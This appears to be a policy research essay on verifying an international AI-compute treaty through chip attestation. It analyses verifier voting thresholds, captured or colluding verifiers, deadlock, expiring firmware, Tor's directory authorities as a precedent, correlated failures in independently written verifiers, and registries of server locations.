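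A check can fail because of forbidden firmware, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a verifier's program that mishandled an unusual case, and the failure alone does not show which. A government that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement must avoid detection or be able to deny what others detect, so it has less to fear if it can always blame a malfunction. But if other governments treat every malfunction as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement.

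Such a government is deterred if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that others catch it and can show that it acted deliberately, L is what it then loses, and G is what it gains by cheating. If the verifiers notice 90% of violations but can pin only one in five of those on A, p is just 18%. Better detection could raise it to 20% at most, so nearly all the room for improvement is in attribution.

The number of chips makes attribution harder. Suppose 10,000 chips report every day and one report in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason, which makes about 30 innocent failures a month. If A also cheats on ten chips a month, three-quarters of the failures are still innocent, and A can plausibly call any one failure a glitch. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from a trial period.

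The states could agree in advance how many failures are normal. If innocent failures are independent, the chance of 45 or more in a 30-day month is about 0.6%, so 45 would be a reasonable trigger for a wider investigation. But A's ten violations a month would raise the average only to 40, so the total would usually stay below the trigger. The states should therefore also pick a tenth of all failures at random and physically inspect each one. If an inspection always recognised cheating, A would have a 35% chance of escaping detection in one month (0.9¹⁰) and a 4% chance over three (0.9³⁰).

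Each step in a dispute discloses a little more about A's chips, so B could raise disputes just to learn about them. Verifiers too may have to accept a limit, and an agreed limit on the number of unfounded disputes would reduce this temptation.

The steps also have to end in a finding of error or malice, or a dispute could stay open for years. The treaty could count a refused inspection, or a chip that A cannot produce, as a finding against A. If inspectors found nothing wrong, the chip would regain its status and the dissenters' objections would stay on the record. The Test-Ban Treaty similarly allows inspectors to attach differing observations to their report. Its council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the request was abusive. Decisions on matters of substance require two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes, so a formal finding would probably need more votes than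 approving the inspection did.

### The chip's status in the meantime

The relying party has to decide how to treat the chip while the steps run, and it may also have to decide whether it has a verdict. Under a three-of-five rule, if all five verifiers vote, at least three will accept or at least three will reject. A deadlock can therefore occur only if at least one doesn't vote, for example if N is offline while A and C accept and B and D reject. Under a four-of-five rule, a three-to-two vote is a deadlock if the treaty requires four votes to reject a chip as well as four to accept it.

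The strictest default is to reject the chip until enough verifiers accept it. The IETF architecture treats a missing result the same way. Under this default, A gains nothing from delay, but an outage at N could leave A unable to use thousands of good chips.

A second option is to keep the chip's last accepted status for a limited time. A week's grace for 10,000 chips is 70,000 chip-days of computing that nobody has verified, and A could try to cause this by interfering with N's connection. The grace period should therefore cover only missing verdicts. It should end as soon as three verifiers reject the chip, and it should not begin if A's operator never sent a report. It should not restart after every failed attempt, because A could then get one grace period after another.

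The remaining option is restricted operation, in which the chip may run small jobs but not join a large training cluster. This would hurt A less than a shutdown while limiting what A could gain by cheating. It works well if the verifiers disagree about policy or one of them is offline. It is much weaker if they disagree about whether the firmware is genuine, because that firmware would have to enforce the restriction. In that case, inspectors would have to disconnect and seal the chip.

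No single default status suits every cause of disagreement, and the verifiers do not know the cause at the start. The chip's status could instead change as they work through the five steps. The chip would keep its old status while the verifiers compared inputs and repeated the challenge, move to restricted operation if they still disagreed after reappraisal, and lose recognition if A refused an inspection.

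### Expiring firmware and the hostage problem

Aarne and Petrie have worked out the most detailed answer to deadlock, but it applies to rules in firmware rather than to evidence. Under their proposal, devices lock down if their firmware expires, so owners cannot avoid new rules by declining to install them. The first firmware versions might last only a month, and more stable ones longer.

The basic design requires all approvers to sign each update. Because the current version expires, any approver can refuse to sign and let every device lock unless the others make concessions. The worst case is an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could keep computing while everyone else's chips stopped. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the life of the current version.

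Approvers can also abuse extensions. Suppose all approvers sign stricter firmware after learning of a new risk, but one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and keeps using it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest three defences and find limits in each.

- **More signatures for an extension.** With three approvers and a majority rule, one cannot extend the old version alone, but two can refuse together and make demands of the third.
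- **Attestation of the firmware version.** Chips could prove which version they run and refuse to return to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.
- **Keys that cannot sign twice.** Each approver's key could sit inside a FlexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. The details still need research.

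States could also use extensions to prolong an attestation verdict, though this is an inference. Old firmware keeps enforcing the same rules, but a verdict becomes less informative to the relying party each day because the operator may have changed the chip since. Extensions of verdicts should therefore be shorter and limited in number. They should also need a signature from each bloc, since A and C could otherwise extend the status of A's chips whenever they liked. If the chip itself counts the signatures, someone could deliver an extension to it secretly, so the chip should accept only extensions that appear in the shared log, where B can see them.

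Aarne and Petrie's other fallback is a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of restrictions that a device returns to when its firmware expires. It would always allow small enough computations, and they compare it to a bill of rights. A good baseline could make extensions unnecessary, and states might more readily accept being outvoted if they could fall back on it. But Aarne and Petrie expect it to be technically very difficult in early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. If verifiers disagreed about evidence, the baseline would be the restricted operation described above, and it would depend on sound firmware in the same way.

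Another option is to accept the veto. If AI development could affect all of humanity, perhaps it should continue only while every major state consents, and a lockdown after failed negotiations would then be the intended result. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research, while chips that ran hospitals or power grids continued under the baseline.

A state has less reason to compromise when it vetoes evidence than when it vetoes firmware. If it blocks new firmware and lets the old version expire, its own chips normally lock along with everyone else's. But if state B rejects the evidence from state A's chips, B's chips keep running, and B's only direct risk is that A will do the same to them.

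## What one captured verifier can do

Somebody captures a verifier when they want a wrong outcome and gain control of its verdicts. The neutral body N is the obvious target, because under a three-of-five rule it decides whenever the two blocs disagree. The analysis below is inference except where it draws on a published proposal for signing devices and one working precedent, the servers that maintain the relay list of the Tor anonymity network.

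### Six things N could try

The table shows what a captured N could do alone. The fourth column assumes the states made N the lead verifier, which combines the others' results and reports to the relying party.

| What N does | Five of five must accept | Three of five must accept | N is the lead verifier | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts bad evidence | Works only if all four others err | Works if two others err | Works | Test chips, comparison of verdicts |
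| Refuses good evidence | Works | Works only if two others are missing | Works | A lower k |
| Delays | Works | Works only if two others are missing | Works | A deadline |
| Leaks evidence | Works | Works | Works | Sending fewer claims |
| Answers one party and ignores another | Works if the other four accept | Works if exactly two others accept | Works | Counting only results in a shared log |
| Signs both an acceptance and a rejection | Works if the other four accept | Works if exactly two others accept | Works | The log, or a key that cannot sign twice |

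A captured lead verifier can do everything on the list. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that each verifier in a chain sign its own result, so that the relying party can detect changes made along the way. If a lead verifier also had to attach the others' signed results, it could no longer invent an acceptance, but it could still withhold one.

No voting rule prevents leaks, and each added verifier makes a leak more likely. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, recommends splitting secret data among operators so that none holds all of it, though this slows processing and increases network traffic.

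The states would also struggle to find out who had leaked a report, because all five verifiers receive identical signed copies.

### Accepting everything or refusing everything

Suppose N accepts all evidence, and each of the other four wrongly accepts 1% of bad evidence, independently of the rest. Under a three-of-five rule, bad evidence passes if at least two of the four err:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006.

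Now suppose N refuses everything instead, and each of the others is unavailable 2% of the time, as in the earlier example. The table gives both results for different values of k.

| Acceptances required (k) | N always accepts: bad evidence passes | N always refuses: good evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 in 100 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4 in a million | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | Always |

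Raising k from three to four makes false acceptance about 150 times rarer. It also lets N's refusals stop the scheme for about four weeks a year, compared with less than a day with k at three. At k = 5, N can stop it permanently. Treaty parties that fear cheating more than obstruction might still choose four, but they would then need a quick way to replace a verifier that keeps refusing.

The 1% error rate is probably too low. N sees the agreed policy and the others' verdicts, so it can tell A which faults they tend to miss. If A picks evidence that each of the others wrongly accepts 10% of the time, that evidence passes about 5% of the time at k = 3 and 0.4% at k = 4.

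The calculation also assumes that the other four verifiers are honest. If A accepts its own chips and its ally C does the same, A needs only N's acceptance to reach three and approve anything it likes. Under a four-of-five rule, or one that requires an acceptance from each bloc, A would still need B or D to accept by mistake, which happens about 2% of the time at a 1% error rate. This supports the stricter rules more strongly than anything in the table, because a loyal ally is much more likely than three independent errors.

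### Two answers from one verifier

A verifier that gives different answers to different parties can do damage even if each answer looks normal. Suppose one of A's chips runs forbidden firmware. A and C accept the chip, and B and D reject it. N publishes a rejection, so the treaty body counts two acceptances and treats the chip as locked. But N also privately sends A a signed acceptance, which A passes to the chip. The chip counts three acceptances and keeps running.

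Blockchain designers face a similar problem when the participant who proposes a block sends different versions to different voters. In the *MonadBFT* (2025) design, each honest voter votes at most once per round, so two versions cannot both get enough votes. With N captured, this guarantee requires quorums of four, for the same reason as with the shared register.

If N signs both an acceptance and a rejection for the same chip and nonce, the two signed verdicts prove misconduct without relying on B's word. The difficulty is getting both verdicts to the same party. If the chip and the treaty body count only verdicts in the shared log, N has to publish the acceptance for it to have any effect. The log also deals with selective silence, in which N answers A but claims that its reply to the treaty body got lost.

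### A key that cannot sign twice

The log reveals a conflicting signature after it has been made, but the signing device described earlier, which Aarne and Petrie propose for firmware approvals, would prevent it. A similar device for verdicts might work as follows.

1. The device creates N's signing key internally and gives the other states evidence that the key has never left it.
2. N submits a verdict. The device looks up the chip's identity and the nonce, and refuses to sign if it has already signed a different verdict for them.
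3. If there is no conflict, the device adds the next serial number and a hash of the previous verdict, and signs.
4. The treaty body checks the numbers in the log. If N's entries jump from 4,101 to 4,103, N has signed something that it has not published.

The device would need little memory. At 64 bytes per verdict, one round for 10,000 chips takes 640 kilobytes, and the device could delete the entries once the round's nonce expired.

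Such devices could also reduce the number of verifiers needed for a shared register. Withstanding two captured verifiers normally takes seven, partly because captured ones can sign contradictory entries. *On Quorum Sizes in DAG-Based BFT Protocols* (2025) describes voting systems that use trusted hardware to prevent this and need only 2f + 1 members to withstand f captured ones, which would be five verifiers here. It warns against running the whole system inside the trusted hardware, since one broken device could then make the whole system fail. It also notes that debate continues over whether designers should keep the larger number anyway.

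If N has only one device, a single hardware fault can stop it from issuing verdicts. A backup with the same key would have its own counter, so the two devices could sign conflicting verdicts. Giving the backup its own key would help, provided that relying parties count both keys as one verifier and check both counters. N would also need a way to correct an honest mistake, so the device would have to allow a new verdict that openly replaces the old one.

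The hardest problem is that the device would sit in the building of the party it is supposed to restrain. A state could spend years in a well-equipped laboratory extracting the key from its own device. Even a perfect device would sign a false acceptance, as long as N asked for only one. The log is probably enough for a treaty body that can read it. The device is more useful for chips that are cut off from outside networks and can't easily check what N has published.

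### Routes to capture

A government can give orders to its own verifier, so it doesn't need to capture it. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but expect the state would try to make them vote as a bloc. Two verifiers from different ministries in B should therefore count as roughly one.

N has to operate from some country and may be subject to its law. The essay from Ritual's engineer describes the national security letter, a US demand for records that forbids the recipient to disclose it. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Such a letter would compel N to hand over its copies of the evidence but not to issue a false verdict, though other legal powers may go further. A treaty could give N's staff and premises immunity like that of diplomats, but the company that hosts N's servers would probably still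 be exposed.

An insider can change a verdict without accessing the signing key, for example by adding a forbidden measurement to the list of reference values. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that verifiers attest to one another before they exchange messages. This would detect altered software, but to detect an altered list, the verifiers would also have to compare hashes of their lists. Requiring two employees to approve every change to the list would make bribery more expensive. Aarne and Petrie suggest background checks on staff at FlexHEG processor factories to look for links to intelligence agencies, and N could use the same checks.

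Once someone has stolen N's key, they no longer need an insider. They can sign verdicts from anywhere, and N's own systems will look normal. If verdicts count only when they are logged, N at least has a chance to notice an entry it did not make.

Alliance pressure takes less effort than any of this and leaves no technical trace. C may depend on A for its defence, and A may only have to mention that dependence. Similarly, if A pays half of N's budget, a threat to stop paying could influence how N decides doubtful cases. Fixing every state's contribution several years in advance would weaken the threat. N can also depend on a supplier, such as the contractor that maintains its software, and that supplier may also sell to D.

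### Why verifiers in different countries may fall together

Suppose each of the five verifiers has a 5% chance of being captured in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three are captured is about 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that captures three at once, the total rises to about 1.1%. These figures are invented, but they show that after the first few verifiers, it may be more useful to remove a common dependency than to add another verifier.

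Location can hide such dependencies. N and D might keep their servers in different countries but rent them from one company headquartered in State A. An order from State A to that company could affect both sets of servers. B and D might also share intelligence systems, so a single break-in could expose both signing keys.

Allied police forces can also act together. *Seizure of the directory authorities could block the Tor network* (Paganini, 2014) reported a warning from the Tor Project that someone might soon try to seize the servers behind its relay list. All nine servers were in Europe and the United States, and the host governments cooperate closely on policing. Seizing five would have left too few for a majority.

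### Tor's directory authorities

Tor hides its users' internet addresses by sending their traffic through a series of volunteer relays. A user's software chooses the relays from a list, which must be trustworthy because an attacker who controlled it could route everyone through their own machines. A small group of servers called directory authorities, run by different operators in several countries, produces the list. nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026) lists one with Riseup Networks in the United States and another with the Chaos Computer Club in Germany.

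Tor's first directory design in effect used a one-of-n rule, because users' software trusted the latest signed list it had downloaded, whichever authority it came from. According to the Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3*, adding authorities therefore made the system less secure. In the next version, the software downloaded each authority's statement separately and accepted what more than half of them supported. However, Tor Project developers found that users then held different sets of statements, which divided the users into distinguishable groups.

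Today the authorities combine their votes before publishing, following the steps in Tor Project's *Outline*. Each authority signs its own view of the relays and sends it to the others. They fetch any votes they have missed and refuse late uploads, because a vote that reached only some of them could lead to different results. Each then calculates the combined list, and they exchange signatures on it. The software accepts a list signed by more than half of the authorities it recognises. A new list comes out every hour, but the software can keep using an expired one for up to 24 hours, so a short failure does not disconnect anyone.

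In early January 2010, the Tor Project discovered that intruders had broken into two of the seven authorities. The intruders would have needed four authorities' signatures to issue a false list. Roger Dingledine, a Tor developer, explained that each authority had a long-term identity key, which was not on the affected machines, and a signing key valid for some months (Tor Project, 2010). The identity keys were therefore probably safe, but the exposed signing keys would have worked until April and May. Dingledine replaced both kinds of key, and users had to upgrade so that their software would stop trusting the old ones.

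The quorum gave the project time to respond, but the intruders may never have tested it. They apparently saw only servers with a lot of bandwidth and did not realise what they had broken into. One of the servers also hosted the project's source code. An attacker who altered that code could in principle have reached users without forging any votes, though the version-control system Git would have revealed changes to the files it managed.

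In a similar case, the *tor daemon Changelog* (2026) records that a release on 13 November removed the keys of an authority called bastet because of a "potential compromise", and that bastet may return with new ones. Three days later, the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026) listed eight authorities. A majority is still five, as it was with nine, but four missing authorities can now block a new list, where it used to take five. Software that has not been upgraded still recognises bastet, so anyone who did steal its key would need only four more to deceive those users.

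Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, showed that a single compromised authority could defeat Tor's majority rule by sending different votes to different authorities. They were working with Tor's security team on fixes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that flooding a majority of the authorities with traffic for five minutes could make a vote fail, because the protocol assumes that messages arrive on time. Both problems arise while the authorities exchange votes. States could avoid much of that exchange by sending signed verdicts straight to a relying party, but they would need it if they kept a shared register.

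Tor shows that independent organisations in several countries can vote every hour for years and keep going after losing some members. It is weaker evidence about rival states, because Tor's operators all want the network to work and none gains from a false list as A would from a false verdict.

### Testing, rotating and removing verifiers

Tor also publishes enough for outsiders to monitor the authorities. On 16 November, the authorities' separate counts of running relays ranged from 8,928 to 9,436. Automated notices from the Tor Project (2025) list authorities that disagree about a relay, run old software or have a certificate close to expiry. Chip verifiers could publish the same kind of record from their result log, using coded chip identities if A objected to revealing its inventory. A verifier that always sided with A in split votes would then stand out within months.

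Test chips with known faults, which N might run as described earlier, give more direct evidence. Suppose each verifier receives 20 faulty test reports a month without knowing they are tests, and three wrong acceptances in a month trigger a review. An honest verifier that wrongly accepted 1% of faulty reports would trigger a review about once in 1,000 months, while one that accepted 30% would trigger a review in 96% of months. But N cannot test itself, and a captured N could tell A's allies which chips were tests, so each state should prepare some test chips of its own.

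A verifier that wrongly accepts only the few bad chips A has named in advance would get a perfect score on every test. The other verifiers can still catch it by reappraising the reports on which it disagreed with them, since they hold the same evidence.

Rotation limits how long a capture is useful. If verifiers changed their signing keys monthly and certified each one with an offline identity key, as in Tor, a stolen signing key would work for at most a month. States could also appoint three neutral bodies and use the verifiers' shared random number to choose which one judges each chip each day. If A had captured one of the three, a given bad chip would have a one-in-243 chance of drawing that body five days in a row. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for FlexHEG factories, which would send processors to randomly chosen testing facilities.

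An attacker could then target the random number itself. Tor's authorities also generate one by committing to secret values and revealing them later. In September, release notes reposted by Openwall (2026) described a flaw that let a malicious authority copy another's commitment, and later its revealed value, which could cause honest authorities to disagree about the result. The procedure proposed earlier for chip verifiers avoids this because each commitment includes the verifier's identity, so a copied commitment fails the check.

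Removal should not always require proof of intent. Two conflicting signatures could suspend a key automatically, because anyone can verify them. For weaker suspicions, bastet is a good model. The project withdrew the keys without having established a compromise and left open the possibility of a return. A government would accept the suspension of a key more easily than a finding that its verifier had lied.

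The states should appoint a reserve for N before they need one, because without N either bloc could veto every chip under a three-vote threshold. They would also have to decide how to treat N's past verdicts. If the verifiers signed separately, the treaty body could recount without N and request fresh evidence from any chip left with fewer than three acceptances. Most compliant chips would have started with four or five acceptances, so the recount would mainly affect chips that had depended on N's vote.

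## Failures that every verifier shares

Using several verifiers helps catch an error only if at least one of them doesn't make it. If all five compare a chip's report with the same wrong reference value, they will all accept a bad chip, and their agreement will be no stronger evidence than one verifier's verdict. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The claims below about verifiers run by rival states are inferred from an old experiment with software, flaws that researchers found in attestation systems, and a registry of server locations that a group of companies has begun to build.

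### What a small shared cause does to the odds

On the earlier assumption of independent 1% error rates, bad evidence passes a four-of-five rule about 5 times in 100 million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each verifier's errors come from a cause that affects all five at once. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of bad evidence. The verifiers' other errors, at 0.9% each, add almost nothing:

0.001 + 5 × 0.009⁴ ≈ 0.00100003.

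| Acceptances required (k of 5) | Bad evidence passes if all errors are independent | Bad evidence passes if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 22 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 560 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 4 | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Because the verifiers share a cause of error, raising k above three prevents hardly any false acceptances but still makes the scheme easier to block. Adding verifiers doesn't help either, since even with 50 of them the rate of false acceptances couldn't fall below 1 in 1,000. That limit would drop to 5 in 100 million only if the shared cause accounted for just one in 200,000 of each verifier's errors.

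Nobody could confirm such a low figure by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when failure rates are extremely low. To be 95% confident that the joint rate was below 5 in 100 million, the states would need about 60 million faulty test reports with no joint errors. At the 20 a month suggested earlier, that would take 250,000 years.

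A failure with a common cause also produces no disagreement between verifiers, so it would never start a dispute. The states should therefore physically inspect some chips that every verifier has accepted. If 100 of A's 10,000 chips were bad and kept passing, 30 random inspections a month would have a 26% chance of including at least one bad chip in the first month and a 97% chance within a year. The inspectors would still have to recognise that the chip was bad.

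### False inputs that look genuine

Every verifier decides whether a chip is genuine by following its certificates back to the chipmaker's key. Google Cloud's documentation for its attestation service calls such chipmakers endorsers and gives AMD, Intel and NVIDIA as examples. Anyone who stole one of these companies' signing keys could certify a device that does not exist, and five honest verifiers would accept its reports. A government could do the same by ordering the company to sign. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by Ritual's engineer, speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every processor they ship. If they do, a secret legal order could force them to hand over the keys of individual machines.

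Reference values carry a similar risk. If N distributed one dated set to all five verifiers to prevent innocent disagreements, a single wrong entry would mislead them all. The states could calculate the values themselves if they had the firmware's source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. This is not yet normal practice. According to the same essay, Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the measurements, but it does not publish the source code, and the build is not reproducible. A verifier can confirm that a machine runs the file Google intended but would have to reverse-engineer the file to learn what it does.

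The chip's own signing key can also be compromised. In autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations that passed the standard checks. A more careful verifier would not have noticed the forgeries, because the signatures were valid. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections.

If A steals one chip's key, it can fake reports only for that chip, and the verifiers can stop trusting the key once they learn of the theft. Stealing the chipmaker's key does more damage, because A can then fake reports for as many nonexistent chips as it likes.

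Automata, which verifies attestations for many blockchain projects, also accepted a forged report on a test network, so any project that relied on its answer alone was exposed too. Some projects had added their own conditions, such as lists of approved software or network addresses. Ritual's engineer found that every network that published a response either already had controls on who could join or introduced them afterwards. States could do the equivalent by recognising only chips on an agreed register, however good the chips' evidence looked.

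### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Each state could write its own verifier and hope that the programs had different bugs. Knight and Leveson tested a similar hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the time, some engineers expected that running several separately written programs for the same task and taking a vote on their output would be far more reliable than running one.

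Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests.

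Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities often failed on the same inputs, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

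Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in theory, but a computer's limited precision can make the answer wrong in borderline cases. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They do not blame the specification for either mistake.

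Voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for one program and 4 in 100,000 for three that vote. The original data imply that three voting programs would have failed only about once in a million inputs if their failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and said that the programs needed more testing and the programmers needed stricter isolation rules. Knight and Leveson answered that, where failure rates were available, their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, although one of those experiments may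 have used harder inputs. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that Kelly had worked on. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reached the same conclusion as their own experiment, using a development method close to the one the critics preferred.

That answers the main criticism fairly well, but Knight and Leveson's claim is narrow. They studied one task, with programs of only 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that voting was useless. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk later described the correlation of faults as still debatable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions can give useful gains even when their failures are not independent.

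Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and a voter would have noticed the conflict. When verifiers report only "accept" or "reject", such conflicts can go unnoticed, because two unrelated bugs can both produce "accept". The verifiers should therefore also exchange what they read from the attestation report, such as the firmware version and the nonce, since a mismatch could reveal a bug behind a unanimous verdict.

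AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026), and researchers have returned to the 1986 question of whether separately written versions fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines it with 12 AI models, 224 problems and five programming languages. If all five states had the same model write their verifiers, they would have little reason to assume that the errors were independent.

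Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers plan for diversity by looking for ways in which several parts could fail together and then changing the design. The states could likewise choose different software libraries for reading certificates, and run all five verifiers on thousands of deliberately malformed reports to find those that more than one verifier wrongly accepts.

A state could also run two programs inside its own verifier. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. B could similarly withhold its verdict whenever its two programs disagreed. This would catch some bugs before they reached the vote.

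### When the checking code travels with the evidence

Separately written verifiers are also more likely to disagree by accident. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would largely prevent this. The vendor of each type of hardware writes and signs a small program that reads the hardware's reports and checks their certificates. Each report arrives with this program or a reference to it. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox, which stops it from interfering with anything else. The verifier then applies its own policy to the output and signs a result that includes the program's hash and, if available, its signer's public key.

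Existing open-source verifiers need a separate plug-in for every type of hardware, and a bug in one plug-in can compromise the verifier's judgement of all the other types. TrustMee is designed so that a faulty program affects only the judgement of the hardware it was written for. The prototype was about as fast as existing software for Intel's processors and less than three milliseconds slower for AMD's.

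The attraction for five states is that all the verifiers would read every report in the same way, but they would also make the same mistakes. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that an approved program checks the evidence correctly, and running it in a sandbox does not correct a wrong answer. The chipmaker would also supply the program that checks its own chips.

Because the signed result identifies the program, a treaty could let states share programs and still require some diversity. It could count an acceptance only if the supporting verdicts came from at least two programs by different authors. For example, A and C might use the chipmaker's program, B and D might use one written in B, and N might use both. The rule should count authors rather than hashes, since changing one character would give the same program a new hash.

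States could share code without planning to, because several might build on the same free software. Project Veraison provides an open-source verifier with reference schemes for different kinds of hardware. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) reported that two of these schemes did not enforce the nonce, so a verifier could accept an old report as a new one. Both were for Trusted Platform Modules, security chips that store keys and measurements. The schemes Sokolov audited for other hardware enforced the nonce. Sokolov disclosed the flaw to the project and tested a fix.

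If all five verifiers had used the affected code, the nonce they generated together would not have protected any of them. N's test chips could have exposed the flaw, but only if some of them sent stale reports. Tests that used only forbidden firmware would have missed it.

### Each observer's own list of device keys

The verifiers would depend less on the chipmaker's certificates if they had their own records of which chips are genuine. The FlexHEG proposal suggests that each party monitoring manufacture publish its own table of device keys. Observers from A, B and N might each watch the factory create a key pair in every chip and record the public key and serial number. B's verifier would then accept a chip only if its certificate was valid and its key was in B's table. A thief with the chipmaker's signing key could still certify an imaginary chip, but could not add it to B's table.

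Such a table would take up only 320 kilobytes for 10,000 chips, with a 32-byte fingerprint for each key. The observers could also compare their tables, and a key that appeared only in A's table would be a good reason to inspect the chip.

The tables would not help if someone extracted the key from a genuine chip after it left the factory, because that key would be in every table. The observers could also all fail to notice that the factory's equipment was secretly keeping copies of the private keys. All three tables would then be accurate, but whoever held the copies could still forge reports.

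Chips that left the factory before the observers arrived would not be in the tables. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts designing them. So for years, verifiers would have to rely on the chipmaker's certificates for many of the chips they checked.

### Evidence of where a machine is

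A valid attestation does not show where the machine is. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in protected environments, explains in *Mind the Gap* that the evidence looks the same whether a server is in a guarded data centre or a garage, even though the server relies on the guards to protect it from physical attack. Flashbots proposes binding the chipmaker's attestation to a second one that depends on the data centre's operator, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

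Google has a public registry where anyone can look up whether a processor's identity belongs to one of its machines, and Flashbots has added this check to its verification software. Intel has described a more general method, in which any operator could sign a statement that it controls a particular machine.

This works for a company that trusts the data centre to keep attackers out. But State B fears an attack by A, and the data centre is in A's territory. If A can give orders to the operator, the operator's signature gives B little more assurance than A's own acceptance.

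Proof of Cloud, a registry that links servers to their physical locations, uses outside witnesses. Secret Labs launched it with Phala, Near, Oasis, Nillion and others in response to the 2025 forgeries, so that operators could check where each other's servers were. zkVerify (2025), another member, describes the first ceremony. Participants attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb with random challenges and compared hashes of the results.

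Members describe the signing rule in slightly different ways. According to zkVerify, "several members" check and sign each entry, and no single group can approve one alone. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that a group of independent members "must all sign off". Both descriptions would be correct if a few members handled each entry and all of them had to agree, but neither gives the number of signers required. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's GitHub page describes the database as "governed and maintained" by the alliance and gives no threshold either. A state that wanted to copy the scheme would need that number to work out how many members an attacker had to capture.

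The registry's members are also very different from a group of rival states. iExec lists companies and blockchain projects: itself, Secret Network, Phala Network, Automata, Primus, Nillion, zkP2P, Oasis, Flashbots, zkVerify and Aleph Cloud. Some compete with one another, but all benefit if customers trust this kind of hardware, so they share a reason to make the registry work. Among rival states, B might prefer a registry that failed whenever it listed A's machines.

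The scheme is still small. Ritual's engineer reports that only the level based on human witnesses is operating, that two levels with cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring are still planned, and that the public cannot yet query the registry. Checking each processor in person is also slow. At eight AI chips per server, 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers, which would take 250 ceremonies the size of the first one to check.

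States could send inspectors as witnesses and require a signature from each bloc before a server went on the register. That would establish where the server was on the day of the visit, but A could open it after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also have to seal the server and return at short notice to check the seal.

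## Appraisal equipment supplied separately by each side

Five verifiers can fail together because they all judge signatures made by the same company's chips. States could avoid this by ignoring the chip's signature and checking the data centre's work with equipment that each side supplies. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes the most detailed version. Nobody has built the system. Cankaya recommends that rival states largely give up on finding a processor that both trust. Each would trust only its own machines, and a result would count only if both sides' machines agreed.

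In this section, A is the inspected state and B is the verifier. Cankaya assumes that A's government and companies may be working together to cheat, and that B's may be trying to steal A's models.

### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

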